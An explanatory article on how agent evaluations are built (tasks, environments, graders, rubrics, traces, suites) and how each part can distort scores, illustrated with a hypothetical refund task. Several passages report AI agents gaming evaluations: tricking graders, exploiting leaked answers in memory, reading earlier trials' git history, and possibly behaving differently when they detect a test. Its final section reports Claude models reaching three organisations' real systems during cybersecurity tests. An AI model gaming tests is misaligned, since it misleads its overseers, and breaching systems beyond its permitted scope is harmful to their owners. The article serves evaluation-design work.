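# Task, environment, grader, rubric, trace and eval suite: the parts of an agent evaluation and what each lets a test show

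## What are the parts of an agent evaluation, and how do they fit together?

An agent evaluation gives an AI agent a job, lets it work on the job with tools, and scores the result. An agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act over many steps, for instance by searching files, running code or changing records. Developers run these evaluations to find out whether a new version works better than the last one, companies run them before letting an agent deal with customers, and governments run them to learn what a model could do if misused. Each evaluation produces a numerical score that depends on half a dozen separate parts, and a fault in any one of them can make the score misleading.

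Older tests of language models had fewer parts. A multiple-choice exam needs only questions, an answer key and a count of the matches. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why agents are harder to test. The test writer must build a setting for the agent to work in and supply the tools, as well as write the question. The agent also returns a piece of code, an edited file or a free-form reply, which an answer key alone can't mark.

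The number of steps also matters, because early mistakes carry over into later steps. For example, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and never recovers from a mistake will finish a ten-step task correctly only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). This is a simplified example, since real agents correct some of their mistakes.

The setting also changes as the agent works on it. An agent that cancels the wrong order in its fourth step faces a different database in its fifth, whereas a wrong answer on an exam doesn't change the next question. There is usually more than one way to do the job, including ways the test's writer never thought of. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes how the company's Claude Opus 4.5 model, asked to sort out a flight booking in a customer service test, found a loophole in the airline's policy. By Anthropic's account, the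 model failed the test as written but gave the customer a better solution.

### A refund, from request to score

A hypothetical online shop wants to know whether an AI agent can handle refund requests. In one such request, a customer asks for $80 back on a broken kettle. The shop's policy lets a support agent refund up to $100 after an identity check, and a database holds the orders.

A *task* is one test item, made up of instructions, a starting state and a criterion of success. In this example, the instructions are to follow the policy and deal with the customer. In the starting state, the database lists order 1042, an $80 kettle, as paid and delivered. The agent succeeds if it checks the customer's identity before issuing a refund, order 1042 ends up with a single refund of $80, and no other order has changed.

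The *environment* is everything the agent can observe or change during the test. It consists of the customer, the database, and the tools for looking up an order, checking identity and issuing a refund. A second language model often plays the customer, because it would be impractical to hire a person to repeat the same complaint two hundred times.

A language model on its own only produces text. The *scaffold*, which many developers call the agent harness, is the software around the model. It puts the policy and the customer's message into a prompt, picks out the model's tool requests, passes them on, and feeds the results back into the next prompt. Any score therefore measures the model and scaffold together. The *evaluation harness*, often confused with the agent harness, is separate software that sets up the database, starts the agent, records what happens, calls the graders and adds up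 the scores.

A *trial* is one attempt by the agent at one task. The agent may handle the same task differently each time because a language model's output varies, so evaluators usually run several trials of each task.

The *trace* is the step-by-step record of one trial. In a trial that goes well, it would contain the customer's complaint, the order lookup, the agent's request for a postcode, the result of the identity check, the call to the refund tool, and a closing message such as "your refund is done". The *outcome* is the state of the environment when the trial ends. In the kettle example, this means whether the database holds an $80 refund against order 1042.

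A *grader* is the procedure that scores an outcome or a trace. A few lines of code can compare the final database with the expected one. Code is much worse at judging whether the agent explained the refund clearly, so the shop writes a *rubric*, a list of criteria, and gives it and the trace to a person or to another language model, called a *model judge*.

The kettle task alone would not test much, so the shop would add others, such as a $150 request that the agent should pass to a human, a customer who fails the identity check, and a cancellation. Tasks that evaluators run and report together form a *suite*. A suite published for others to use is usually called a benchmark.

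### Saying it and doing it

An agent can write "Your refund is done" in the trace when the database has no row for that refund. The refund tool may have timed out, the agent may have refunded order 1024 by mistake, or it may never have called the tool. The agent can also issue the correct refund but reach its step limit before it tells the customer.

Anthropic's guide makes the same distinction with the example of an agent that says at the end of the transcript that it has booked a flight. The outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The guide also describes how WebArena, a benchmark for agents that use web browsers, grades tasks that modify data. When the task is to place an order, the graders check for it in the site's records, because a confirmation page can appear even if no order was placed.

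So the grader should check the database to see whether the money was refunded. But if the agent skips the identity check and pays anyway, the orders table will look exactly as it would after a proper refund. The evidence of the skipped check is in the trace, or in a log of tool calls that the environment keeps. The kettle task therefore needs a grader for the outcome and a grader for the trace.

Anthropic's guide includes a sketch of a refund test much like this one, with four graders:

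- A check on the final state requires a resolved ticket and a processed refund.
- A check on tool calls requires an identity check, a refund of at most $100 and a confirmation to the customer.
- A limit caps the conversation at ten turns.
- A model judge applies a rubric with three lines, on empathy, on clear explanation, and on whether the agent based its reply on the policy it had looked up.

The company says that it put in so many for illustration, and that tests of conversational agents in practice mostly rely on model judges.

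Anthropic lists three ways to combine the results of several graders: require every grader to pass, require a weighted total to reach a threshold, or use a mixture of the two. The choice can decide whether a trial passes. Suppose the database check has a weight of 0.5, the tool-call check 0.3 and the rubric 0.2, and the pass mark is 0.7 (all invented numbers). An agent that refunds the right amount, skips the identity check and writes a polite message scores 0.5 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.7 and passes. The same trial fails if every grader must pass. A mixture would suit the shop best, with the identity check compulsory and the message's politeness counted in the weighted total.

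### Words that clash

Evaluation reports often use the same words for different things, especially "task". Anthropic uses it to mean a single test item. In Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, a task combines a dataset of items, a "solver" that produces the answers and a "scorer" that marks them. Each item is called a "sample". METR, a research nonprofit that measures how long a job AI agents can complete, groups related tasks into "task families". "The agent failed one task in ten" could therefore mean that it failed one item in ten or one dataset in ten.

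"Environment" has a similar problem. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains a system by rewarding what it does, the environment often includes the tasks and the reward as well as the setting. When it does, the grader is part of the environment, so a researcher in that field who reports changing the environment may have changed the grading.

Government guidance adds further variants of these terms. *Best Practice* (2026) is from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It formally excludes agent evaluations from its scope but says that many of its practices apply to them. Its closing list of terms overlaps only partly with Anthropic's.

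| Word | In the refund example | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Task | One item: the $80 kettle request | Inspect: a dataset, a solver and a scorer together, with "sample" for one item. METR: one member of a "task family". International Network: "test item" for a single question or problem |
| Environment | Database, tools and simulated customer | Reinforcement learning: often the tasks and the reward too |
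| Outcome | The state of the database at the end | Zhu and colleagues: whatever the agent produces, including a written reply |
| Grader | Code, a person or a model that gives the score | Inspect: "scorer". Zhu and colleagues: part of the "reward design" |
| Rubric | A list of criteria, often with weights | International Network: a set of discrete scoring levels, each with explicit criteria |
| Trace | The record of one trial | Anthropic: also "transcript" or "trajectory". International Network: "transcript/logs", for any records from using an AI system |
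| Harness | Either the scaffold or the software that runs the test | Anthropic: "agent harness" for the scaffold and "evaluation harness" for the software that runs the test |
| Evaluation | The whole activity of testing | International Network: one set of tasks, with "testing run" for several sets together |

The row on outcomes matters because it affects what a grader has to check. If a written reply counts as an outcome, then a grader that reads only the reply "your refund is done" counts as checking the outcome. This is reasonable for a research question, where the written answer is the product, but it would be a mistake for a refund, where the reply doesn't show whether the money was returned.

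The most likely source of a common vocabulary is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On 30 January 2026 it released a draft, AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations of language models and agents. According to the accompanying announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft has three parts, on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results, plus a glossary. In the announcement, NIST also invited readers to suggest, by 31 March, more terms for the glossary and terms the field should standardize.

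NIST does not appear to have issued a final version of AI 800-2. The International Network, whose guidance builds on it, still cited it as an initial public draft in July 2026. AI 800-2 has therefore not fixed any terms yet, and the practices it proposes are voluntary in any case. Even the International Network, which includes the United States, uses "capability elicitation" for what the draft calls "performance optimisation". Both terms mean getting a model to perform at the level the test is meant to measure.

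A final text may also appear under an unfamiliar name. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that a recent executive order requires US agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". The NIST centre behind the draft has changed its name to match. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the centre's next draft on evaluation, SP 2400-801, which belongs to a different series and deals with uplift, meaning how much a system adds to what a person could do without it.

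### From a pass to a prediction

Suppose the grader passes the kettle trial. The shop has no interest in the verdict for its own sake. It wants to know what the agent will do with real customers next month, and getting there takes a chain of inferences:

grader's verdict → task solved → capability → behaviour in use

Zhu and colleagues named the two conditions that the early links depend on. *Outcome validity*, which connects the verdict to the task, means that the grader passes an attempt if and only if the agent solved the task. *Task validity*, which connects the task to the capability, means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the capability the test is meant to measure. Because each condition runs in both directions, each can fail in two ways.

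The kettle example shows how easily outcome validity can fail. In Anthropic's sketch, the two code checks on the refund require that it has been processed and is no more than $100. An agent that refunds $95 on the $80 order passes both checks despite refunding too much, which is a false pass. If the shop's database marks every refund as "pending" until the bank confirms it overnight, a correct refund fails the check that it has been processed, which is a false fail.

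A task can be invalid even when its grader is perfect. An agent that always checks identity and then pays whatever sum the customer names will solve the kettle task every time. Because the customer asks for only $80, the task doesn't reveal that the agent ignores the $100 limit. The $150 request would. A task can also be impossible to solve correctly. If a typing error in the starting data makes the identity tool reject the customer's real postcode, no agent can solve the task within the policy, and a failure gives no information about the agent.

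The definitions are less clear in use than on paper. The best-known example from Zhu and colleagues concerns the airline part of τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should recognise this and decline. They found that an agent that returns only empty responses scores 38% on the benchmark, while an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 35%. They classify this as a task validity problem, because the first agent succeeds without any knowledge of ticketing rules.

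This case could equally be classed as a problem of outcome validity. If the task was to recognise the request as impossible and decline it, the silent agent did not solve it, and the grader was wrong to pass it. The classification depends on the criterion of success. If the criterion is "the ticket is unchanged", silence meets it and the task needs a stricter criterion. If it is "the agent declined the request", the grader needs fixing. The problem can't be classified unless the criterion has been written down precisely.

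Such faults were common in 2025. Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks in detail and found flaws in outcome validity in seven and in task validity in seven. They chose benchmarks that were popular and had open code, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field. But each benchmark was either used by large AI developers or had won an academic award, so one would hope for better than average quality.

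Even when both conditions hold, solving these particular tasks is not quite the same as having the capability. In a separate report, AI 800-3, NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If the shop writes forty refund tasks and the agent solves thirty-six, the 90% score describes those forty. The shop wants to make a claim about refund requests of that kind in general, which is more uncertain because the forty tasks are only a sample, and the shop's own staff picked them.

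Neither condition covers the last link, from capability to behaviour in use. That link requires what the International Network calls external validity, meaning that results under test conditions carry over to real ones. The Network advises evaluators of a customer-facing application to match the prompt format, interaction style and task difficulty of real usage. It says the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires evaluations to demonstrate external validity, internal validity and reproducibility.

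Capability also differs from inclination. An agent that can check identity may still skip the check when an impatient customer pushes for the money. The International Network classes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a given way as a separate type, called propensity evaluations. A suite of polite simulated customers would not serve as one. The Network also warns that a model may behave differently when something in its input suggests a test, and that it may have detected the test even if it never mentions the possibility. The shop could give such a hint by accident if it named its simulated customer Test User and numbered the kettle order 0001.

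## What makes a good task, and what does solving it show?

A first draft of the kettle task might read "A customer is unhappy about a broken kettle. Sort it out." This is nearly useless as a test item, even though someone who works at the shop would know roughly what to do. A replacement, a voucher or a refund could each arguably count as sorting it out, and the grader would reject some of these for reasons the agent could not have known.

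Besides instructions, a starting state and a success criterion, a usable specification says what means the agent may use and how much time or money it may spend. It also comes with a reference solution, a known correct solution that the grader should accept. Each task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of jobs done at a computer's command line, packages these as a written instruction, a container (a sealed-off computer system with its own files and software), a set of tests and a working solution, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). METR's *Specification*, a guide for people who write its tasks, also suggests recording what the task should test, which steps will be hard and how long a person would need. Without a record of what the task should test, nobody can judge whether an agent passed by using the right capability.

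Here is the vague kettle task next to a sound one:

| Part | Vague version | Sound version | What the change fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Sort out the customer's kettle problem | Follow the attached policy: check identity, then refund the price paid, up to $100. Pass anything larger to a human | An agent that offered a voucher could claim success |
| Starting state | A customer with a broken kettle | Order 1042 is an $80 kettle, paid, delivered and not yet refunded. The simulated customer knows the postcode on file. The database is fresh for each trial | The identity check might have been impossible, or a refund left over from an earlier trial might have counted as a pass |
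| Permitted means | Not stated | Tools to look up orders, check identity, issue refunds and pass a case to a human. No direct access to the database | An agent that wrote the refund straight into the database would have broken no rule |
| Success criterion | The customer is happy | The identity check succeeds before any refund. Order 1042 ends with one refund of $80, pending or processed. No other order changes | A customer who received $95 would be happy too |
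| Limit | None | Thirty tool calls or ten minutes | Some agents might have had longer than others |
| Reference solution | None | A script that finds the order from the customer's message, checks the postcode and refunds $80 | Nobody knew whether the task was possible or whether the grader worked |

The instructions must match the grading criterion. Because the grader accepts only a refund of $80, the instructions must tell the agent to refund the price paid. Otherwise, an agent that added $5 for return postage would fail for breaking a rule it was never given.

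The grader has to look at whether the agent did the identity check, because the policy makes that step part of the job. This is an exception to the advice in *Good Benchmarks*, an essay based on building Terminal-Bench. In it, Bercovich (2026) argues that tests should grade the result and leave the method to the agent, except where a rule about method prevents cheating. That is sensible for most steps. For example, it shouldn't matter whether the agent looks up the order before or after it greets the customer.

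Time limits affect scores too. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) revised a benchmark of programming jobs taken from real software projects and gave each agent 50 minutes per task. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash ran out of time on 78 of the 642 tasks but still passed 65 of those 78, because the harness graded whatever code existed at the deadline. It failed the other 13, about 2% of all the tasks, and some of those failures may reflect speed more than skill.

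### Passing without the capability

An agent that gives only empty responses scores 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks, which matches the share of those tasks that are impossible requests. Zhu and colleagues found that the benchmark passes an agent on any impossible request if the database hasn't changed. Only 6% of the retail tasks are impossible, so an agent that does nothing scores much lower there.

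This makes other agents' scores harder to interpret too. An agent that gives up or crashes halfway through a conversation also leaves the database unchanged, so the GPT-4o agent's 35% could include some tasks where it recognised an impossible request and some where it got stuck.

The shop's $150 request has the same weakness if the criterion is "no refund appears". The shop could fix this by requiring the agent to hand the case to a human and give the reason, but an agent that hands every case to a human would then succeed. Anthropic recommends testing both cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it shouldn't. The shop could do this by writing its tasks in pairs, each with one request to grant and a similar one to refuse. An agent that always pays or never pays would pass half of the tasks but fail every pair.

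Instructions can also give the answer away. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 22 tasks for this reason. One of them, from an encrypted email program, specified which block of code to change. The repaired version describes only how the program should behave when decryption fails. In the kettle example, the instruction "refund $80 on order 1042" would have the same flaw, because it would test little more than whether the agent can call a tool.

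### Failing despite the capability

The opposite fault usually arises when the grader checks something the instructions never mentioned. Anthropic reports that an audit of Terminal-Bench found this problem with file paths. If the instructions ask for a script without saying where to save it, and the tests look for it at a specific path, an agent can write a correct script and still fail.

Anthropic also describes a subtler case from METR. Several of METR's tasks set a target score for the agent to reach, but the grader passed only agents that exceeded it. This penalised models that followed the instructions and stopped at the target, while models that ignored the target and kept going could pass, so the error could change which of two models looked better. The same error in the shop example would be a policy that allows refunds "up to $100" and a grader that accepts only amounts below $100,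 which would show up only when a refund was exactly $100.

This account comes from Anthropic, whose Claude models were among those penalised. METR has confirmed similar problems. In January, METR (2026) removed 15 of the original 170 tasks in its suite and updated 53. METR said the changes generally dealt with confusing descriptions, tasks that were easy to cheat on, and scoring errors, though 13 of the updates changed only the estimate of how long a task would take a person.

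Dan and colleagues provide the best count of unstated requirements, which they found in 141 of 731 programming tasks (19%). In one of these tasks, the agent had to list the applications installed on a Mac. The instructions implied that if an application's name was unreadable, the agent should use the name of its folder, so two agents reported "Sample.app". The hidden test expected "Sample". No agent had solved this task, but all five systems the researchers tried solved it once the instructions mentioned removing the ".app".

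Dan and colleagues made 94 of these repairs in a final review of the whole set, mostly by briefly stating a requirement the tests already enforced. Agents may well have been guessing the missing detail correctly in some of those tasks, so the repairs don't show that 19% of the tasks had been failing good agents.

### The checks, and what gets past them

Anthropic's proposed standard for a task is that two experts in the subject should independently reach the same verdict on whether an attempt passes. Bercovich has a stricter version, in which each expert writes a grader from the task description alone, and any solution that passes one grader should pass the other. The vague kettle task would fail, since one expert would require a refund and the other would accept a replacement.

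But experts can agree for bad reasons. Two of the shop's staff might both assume that delivery charges are never refunded because that has always been the shop's custom, which the agent doesn't know about. According to Bercovich, reviewers of Terminal-Bench tasks often complain that a task leaves something out, and its author replies that the point is standard in the field. Bercovich's remedy is to make the author cite an authority. Experts who read only the task description will also miss a bug in the grader's code.

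Running the *reference solution* catches many such bugs and shows that there is at least one way to succeed. But the solution usually reflects the task author's assumptions. The reference solution to the Mac task removed ".app" and so passed the hidden test, despite the gap in the instructions. Bercovich adds that a reference solution should find the answer the way an agent would have to. A script for the shop task that simply refunded order 1042 would pass even if the customer's message didn't indicate which order to refund.

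A *do-nothing agent* submits an empty answer, which the grader should reject. Running one would have immediately exposed the problem in τ-bench. But a grader that rejects an empty answer may still accept one that took only slightly more effort. Dan and colleagues discarded one task about temporary data storage because its tests would accept a program whose "save" function did nothing and whose "fetch" function always reported failure. This check would also miss an agent that pays every customer without reading the policy, so the shop should try a few other mindless agents too.

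*Human attempts* test the instructions on someone who doesn't already know the answer. METR's *Quality Assurance* guide says the tester should be skilled in the field, not be the task's author, and work with the same resources as the agent. Dan and colleagues tested their repaired instructions in a similar way. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, worked from the new text, and they accepted the repair only if the result passed the hidden tests.

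When a person solves a task, it shows that the task is possible for that person, who may have guessed an unstated convention correctly or taken the one approach that the grader accepts. People are also less likely than an agent to stumble on a strange shortcut, because they rarely make hundreds of attempts. Having people attempt long tasks is also expensive. In its January revision, METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks it expected to take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

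The easiest check on a task is its pass rate. Anthropic advises that a task is most likely broken if a leading model fails it in every one of many trials. SWE-Bench Pro offers some support. Dan and colleagues followed up 27 repairs to task instructions. Of these, 18 were to tasks that every agent had failed before, and all the leading systems now solve 15.

The largest study of the question points the other way. Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, examined 125 candidate tasks for a new version of Terminal-Bench that no agent had passed honestly. They sorted them as follows:

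- 78 held up, in that the reference solution passed, technical breakdowns didn't account for most of the failures, and there was no firm evidence of a way to cheat.
- 14 had a reference solution that failed.
- 8 had failed mainly because of technical breakdowns.
- 4 were passable only by tricking the grader.
- 21 lacked enough evidence to decide.

The researchers could show a fault in only 26 of the 125, or 21%. That probably understates the problem, because a task with an unstated requirement can pass all of their checks, as the Mac task would have done if its other runs had been clean. The evidence for 53 of the 78 is also thin, because each had only one recorded run of the reference solution. Still, people wrote these tasks to defeat the best agents, so many of them are probably hard rather than faulty. Anthropic's rule seems more reliable for a shop testing ordinary refunds, where a capable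 agent should not fail every time.

A pass rate above zero doesn't show that a task is sound either. Among submissions that Terminal-Bench's reviewers had rejected, Lue Chee Lip and colleagues found an average pass rate of 17% for ambiguous tasks and 41% for tasks with graders that agents could trick. Checking only tasks with a pass rate of zero would miss many tasks with either flaw.

Language models can now do some of this checking. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an agent built on Claude read the files of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported major faults in 25.7% of the tasks, though I would treat these faults as suspected rather than confirmed.

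The researchers compared a similar audit of Terminal-Bench 2 with repairs that its maintainers had made independently. The audit had found 14 of the 21 faults the maintainers repaired, but only 58% of its findings clearly matched one of them. Its true precision is somewhat higher, because the maintainers hadn't fixed everything. Human review of such lists is still worthwhile. Dan and colleagues' engineers, for example, left 43 of 200 flagged tasks unchanged.

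### When the answer was in the training data

None of these checks detects *contamination*, the presence of the task or its answer in the model's training data. When a task is contaminated, the reference solution still passes, the empty answer still fails, and the experts still agree. Contamination also raises the pass rate, which can look like better performance.

Contamination weakens the inference from a solved task to the capability. If a model reproduces a bug fix that it saw in training, the bug really is fixed and the grader is right to pass it, but the user wants help with bugs that nobody has fixed yet. A failure is still informative, and is if anything stronger evidence against the model, because it failed even with a possible head start.

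Programming benchmarks are especially exposed to leaked answers because they often draw on public projects whose fixes are also public. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the projects and fixes in SWE-Bench Pro are older than the models they tested. They cut off internet access so that agents couldn't look up answers during a trial, but a model could still have memorised them beforehand. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the revised tasks, and we can't tell from the score alone how much of that came from memory.

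If the shop published its tasks along with the expected database, a later model might have learned that order 1042 gets $80. Changing the order number, the product and the price would expose a model that had memorised only the answer, but not one that had been trained on many similar refund tasks, though that model may have learned something useful.

The main defence against models training on a task is to keep it secret. METR tells its testers not to post details of a task publicly, and to use AI tools only if the provider won't train on their data. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the task for faults.

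### Precise tasks and loosely specified work

Most of the repairs described so far make instructions more precise, but Bercovich observes that very few people write a full page of requirements before handing a job to an agent. A test with instructions that detailed measures how well an agent works for people who are unusually careful when they delegate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its tasks as "cleaner" than real work, which usually depends on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and other people. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when their work was scored as a whole instead of by an algorithm. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls many of the tasks extremely unrealistic and warns against reading too much into the results.

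One response is to take tasks from real work. *TerminalWorld* (2026) is a benchmark built from recordings of people using the command line, and the best model solved 62.5% of its verified tasks. Scores on these tasks correlated only weakly (0.20) with scores on Terminal-Bench, which uses tasks that experts wrote for it. The study covered only eight models and six agent products, so the exact correlation is uncertain. It also doesn't show that loose wording caused the difference, since the two benchmarks may differ in many other ways.

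Making a precise task vague is a poor way to imitate real work. Bercovich complains about task writers who start with instructions that work and delete words until agents fail. An employee can usually ask for a missing fact, but an agent in most of these tests has nobody to ask and must guess. If restoring one sentence turns a very hard task into a very easy one, the task was mostly testing whether the agent could guess what that sentence said.

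The shop has a better option because its test includes a customer, who can be as vague as real customers are while the policy and the success criterion stay precise. Suppose a customer writes "that kettle never worked, can you sort it out?", and the database shows that she has bought two kettles. The agent passes if it asks which one she means before it pays, and then refunds the right one. Two experts could agree on whether it passed, and the task would still test how the agent handles an unclear request. This works only where the shop knows what a good response would be. If its most experienced staff would disagree about whether to refund a kettle the customer had dropped, a pass would mainly show that the agent agreed with whoever wrote the task.

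## How do the environment and the scaffold change the score?

Suppose a contractor reruns the shop's refund tasks with the same model, instructions and graders, and gets a score eight points lower. The contractor's machines may have less memory, its copy of the refund tool may time out more often, or its scaffold may drop the start of long conversations. Differences like these have changed published scores by far more than eight points.

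An environment has six main parts, and each can make a task easier, harder or impossible:

| Part | In the refund test | How it can change the score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The orders, the customers and the policy | If every customer has only one order, the agent never has to work out which order a complaint is about |
| Tools | Order lookup, identity check, refund, handover to a human | A refund tool that often times out fails good agents |
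| Permissions | What the tools allow the agent to do | If the refund tool rejects anything over $100, the agent can't break the limit even if it tries |
| Network access | None, apart from the connection to the model | An agent with internet access may find the answers, or affect real systems |
| Simulated user | A second model that plays the customer | A customer who volunteers her postcode makes the identity check easier |
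| Computing resources | Memory, processor time, a time limit and a budget of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) | An agent may run out before it finishes |

The test copy of a tool should have the same permissions as the live one, because the shop wants to know how the agent will perform at work. If the live refund tool blocks anything over $100, the test copy should too. A pass on the $150 request then shows that the agent and tool together are safe, but not that the agent would have kept to the limit on its own. If the shop later switches to a tool without the block, it will need to test again.

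For each trial, the evaluation harness builds a new environment from a saved copy and lets the agent work until it finishes or reaches a limit. The harness then stops the agent so that nothing changes during grading, and saves the final database and the trace. After grading, it deletes the environment.

### Starting clean

If the harness doesn't reset the environment properly, later trials can benefit from earlier ones. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by reading the previous trials' git history, a log of changes to the code.

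A reset doesn't help if the fresh copy also contains the answer. Zhu and colleagues describe such a leak in KernelBench, a benchmark in which agents write fast programs for graphics chips. The benchmark left the correct results in the chip's memory, where an agent's program could get them by reading past the area it was supposed to use. The shop would make a similar mistake if it stored the expected final orders in a table that the order lookup tool could search.

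Leftovers from earlier trials can also lower scores. Suppose the shop runs the kettle task twenty times on one machine, and old files fill the disk during the fifth trial. The agent fails that trial and the fifteen after it. All sixteen failures have the same cause, so statistical formulas that treat the trials as independent would make the shop far too confident in the result.

Outside services cause similar problems. Zhu and colleagues mention that rate limits on the websites in WebArena, the web-browsing benchmark, stopped agents from completing tasks. They recommend that an evaluation detect such interruptions, stop and inform the user. The shop could instead exclude the trials in which its refund tool was down and report how many there were. It should first check that the agent didn't cause the outage by calling the tool too often, because excluding trials in which it did would hide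 a real failure.

### Frozen and live environments

Zhu and colleagues advise benchmark developers to freeze the environment when they release it and not to rely on websites that keep changing. If the environment hasn't changed, a higher score in October than in March is evidence about the agent.

Freezing an environment completely is hard. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from the papers' own code and data. Its developers had checked by hand that each paper's results were reproducible, but one paper's code downloaded a dataset from an address that later stopped working, which made the task impossible although nobody had edited it. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post from the team that runs the benchmark's leaderboard, adds that web tasks also get harder as more sites put up CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep bots out.

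Only a live environment shows whether an agent can cope with the web as it is this week, or with the returns policy that the shop changed on Monday. But if the score falls, the shop can't tell whether the agent got worse or the job got harder. Running the old agent alongside the new one roughly doubles the cost of the test, but it mostly solves this problem because both agents face the same conditions.

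Even frozen benchmarks need repairs, and old scores may not be comparable with new ones afterwards. Terminal-Bench's maintainers now use version numbers to show what each change requires. If the tasks, tools or computing resources change, everyone must rerun their agents. If only the graders change, the old results must be regraded, and if only the documentation changes, the old scores remain valid. Regrading is much cheaper than rerunning, but it is possible only if the harness saved what the agents produced.

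### Real and simulated customers

A simulated customer saves the cost of hiring people and lets the shop include fraudulent and furious customers as often as it likes without annoying real people. The shop also knows the right answer because it wrote the case.

The simulated customer can make mistakes too. It might wrongly give its order number as 1024, or forget that it has a postcode, and the agent will fail a task it could have completed. It might also accept a $95 refund without comment where a real customer would have noticed the error, or explain its problem more clearly than most people do. The shop could replace the model with a fixed script, which would remove the variation between trials, but a script can't answer questions its writer didn't expect.

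Real customers provide better evidence about whether the agent helps people, but they make a poor test. Anthropic points out that A/B testing, which gives different customers different versions of the agent, measures actual user outcomes but takes days or weeks, needs enough traffic, and covers only changes already released to customers. User feedback is sparse and skews towards severe problems. Nobody has written down the correct outcome in advance, and the shop may never find out whether the kettle was broken.

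A good score with simulated customers therefore shows that the agent can follow the policy in cases the shop thought of, with customers who behave like the simulated ones. To learn whether the agent does as well with real customers, the shop could have staff review a few hundred real refund conversations and compare the error rate with the rate in simulation. If the agent makes many more mistakes with real people, the simulated customers are probably too easy.

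### Memory, time and tokens

Computing resources can change a score by more than the difference between two leading models. The best measurements of this effect come from Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026). Anthropic had noticed that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard, and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of faults in its own cluster.

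The cause was that the two setups enforced memory limits differently. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's cluster treated that amount as a hard limit and shut down any container that exceeded it, even briefly. The leaderboard's provider let containers exceed it briefly.

Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six settings, from strict enforcement to no limit at all, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. More generous limits helped in two different ways:

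- Between the strict limit and three times that limit, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate didn't change by more than chance would explain. Most of the trials that had crashed were going to fail anyway.
- Between three times the limit and no limit, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the success rate rose by almost 4. The agent was now solving tasks that it couldn't have solved with less memory.

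Removing the limits added 6 points in total. Looser limits also changed which skills the test rewarded. On a task that involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models start by installing many standard software packages. Under a tight memory limit, they run out of memory before writing any code. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and are unaffected.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software, where five times the memory added only 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic found an effect in the same direction in several of its own models but hasn't rigorously tested anyone else's. It also noticed that pass rates seem to vary with the time of day, perhaps because heavy traffic slows the connection to the model, but it hasn't measured this.

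Anthropic recommends scepticism about any lead of less than 3 points unless both agents ran under the same documented conditions. This threshold may be too low, because it is based on the moderate range of settings, where scores differed by just under 2 points, plus ordinary sampling error. A reader who knows nothing about either setup can't rule out that the setups alone caused a difference of up to 6 points.

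Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since used Anthropic's method to set the limits for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with far more resources than necessary, then chose limits that don't affect the scores. Every task now has a time limit of eight hours, which leading models rarely if ever reach.

Token limits remain a problem. The maintainers say the errors left in version 4.0 are largely model refusals and answers that exceed the maximum length. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and sometimes hit the maximum. The maintainers say a setting that allows longer outputs might have helped, but they hadn't turned it on. Sonnet 5's score may therefore depend partly on that setting.

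Generous limits are suited to finding out what a model can do at all. They are less useful to the shop, which pays for every token and whose customers won't wait eight hours for an $80 refund. The shop should test the agent under the limits it will have in actual use, and report the cost of handling each refund next to the pass rate.

### Checking that the environment is sealed

Most test environments are supposed to be cut off from the outside world, and evaluators tend to rely on this without checking it often enough. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems during tests. The models were asked to break into fictional targets on a simulated network and were told they had no internet access. The machines were in fact online, because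 of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environments it was using.

Neither company noticed at the time. Anthropic found the incidents, which involved six runs, only when it searched the records of 141,006 past runs. OpenAI's disclosure that its own models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test prompted the search. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then hadn't detected anything either.

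Anthropic later reported that its first search had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts from a much wider range of work and found no further cases of similar severity. Anthropic had honestly reported the three incidents it first found, but it had searched too few transcripts, and an evaluator who reports no escapes may have done the same.

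Seven runs would hardly change an average score, but every run in a misconfigured environment took place under conditions other than the stated ones, whether or not the model accessed anything outside it. For example, a model with internet access can look things up, so its success is weaker evidence of what it can do alone.

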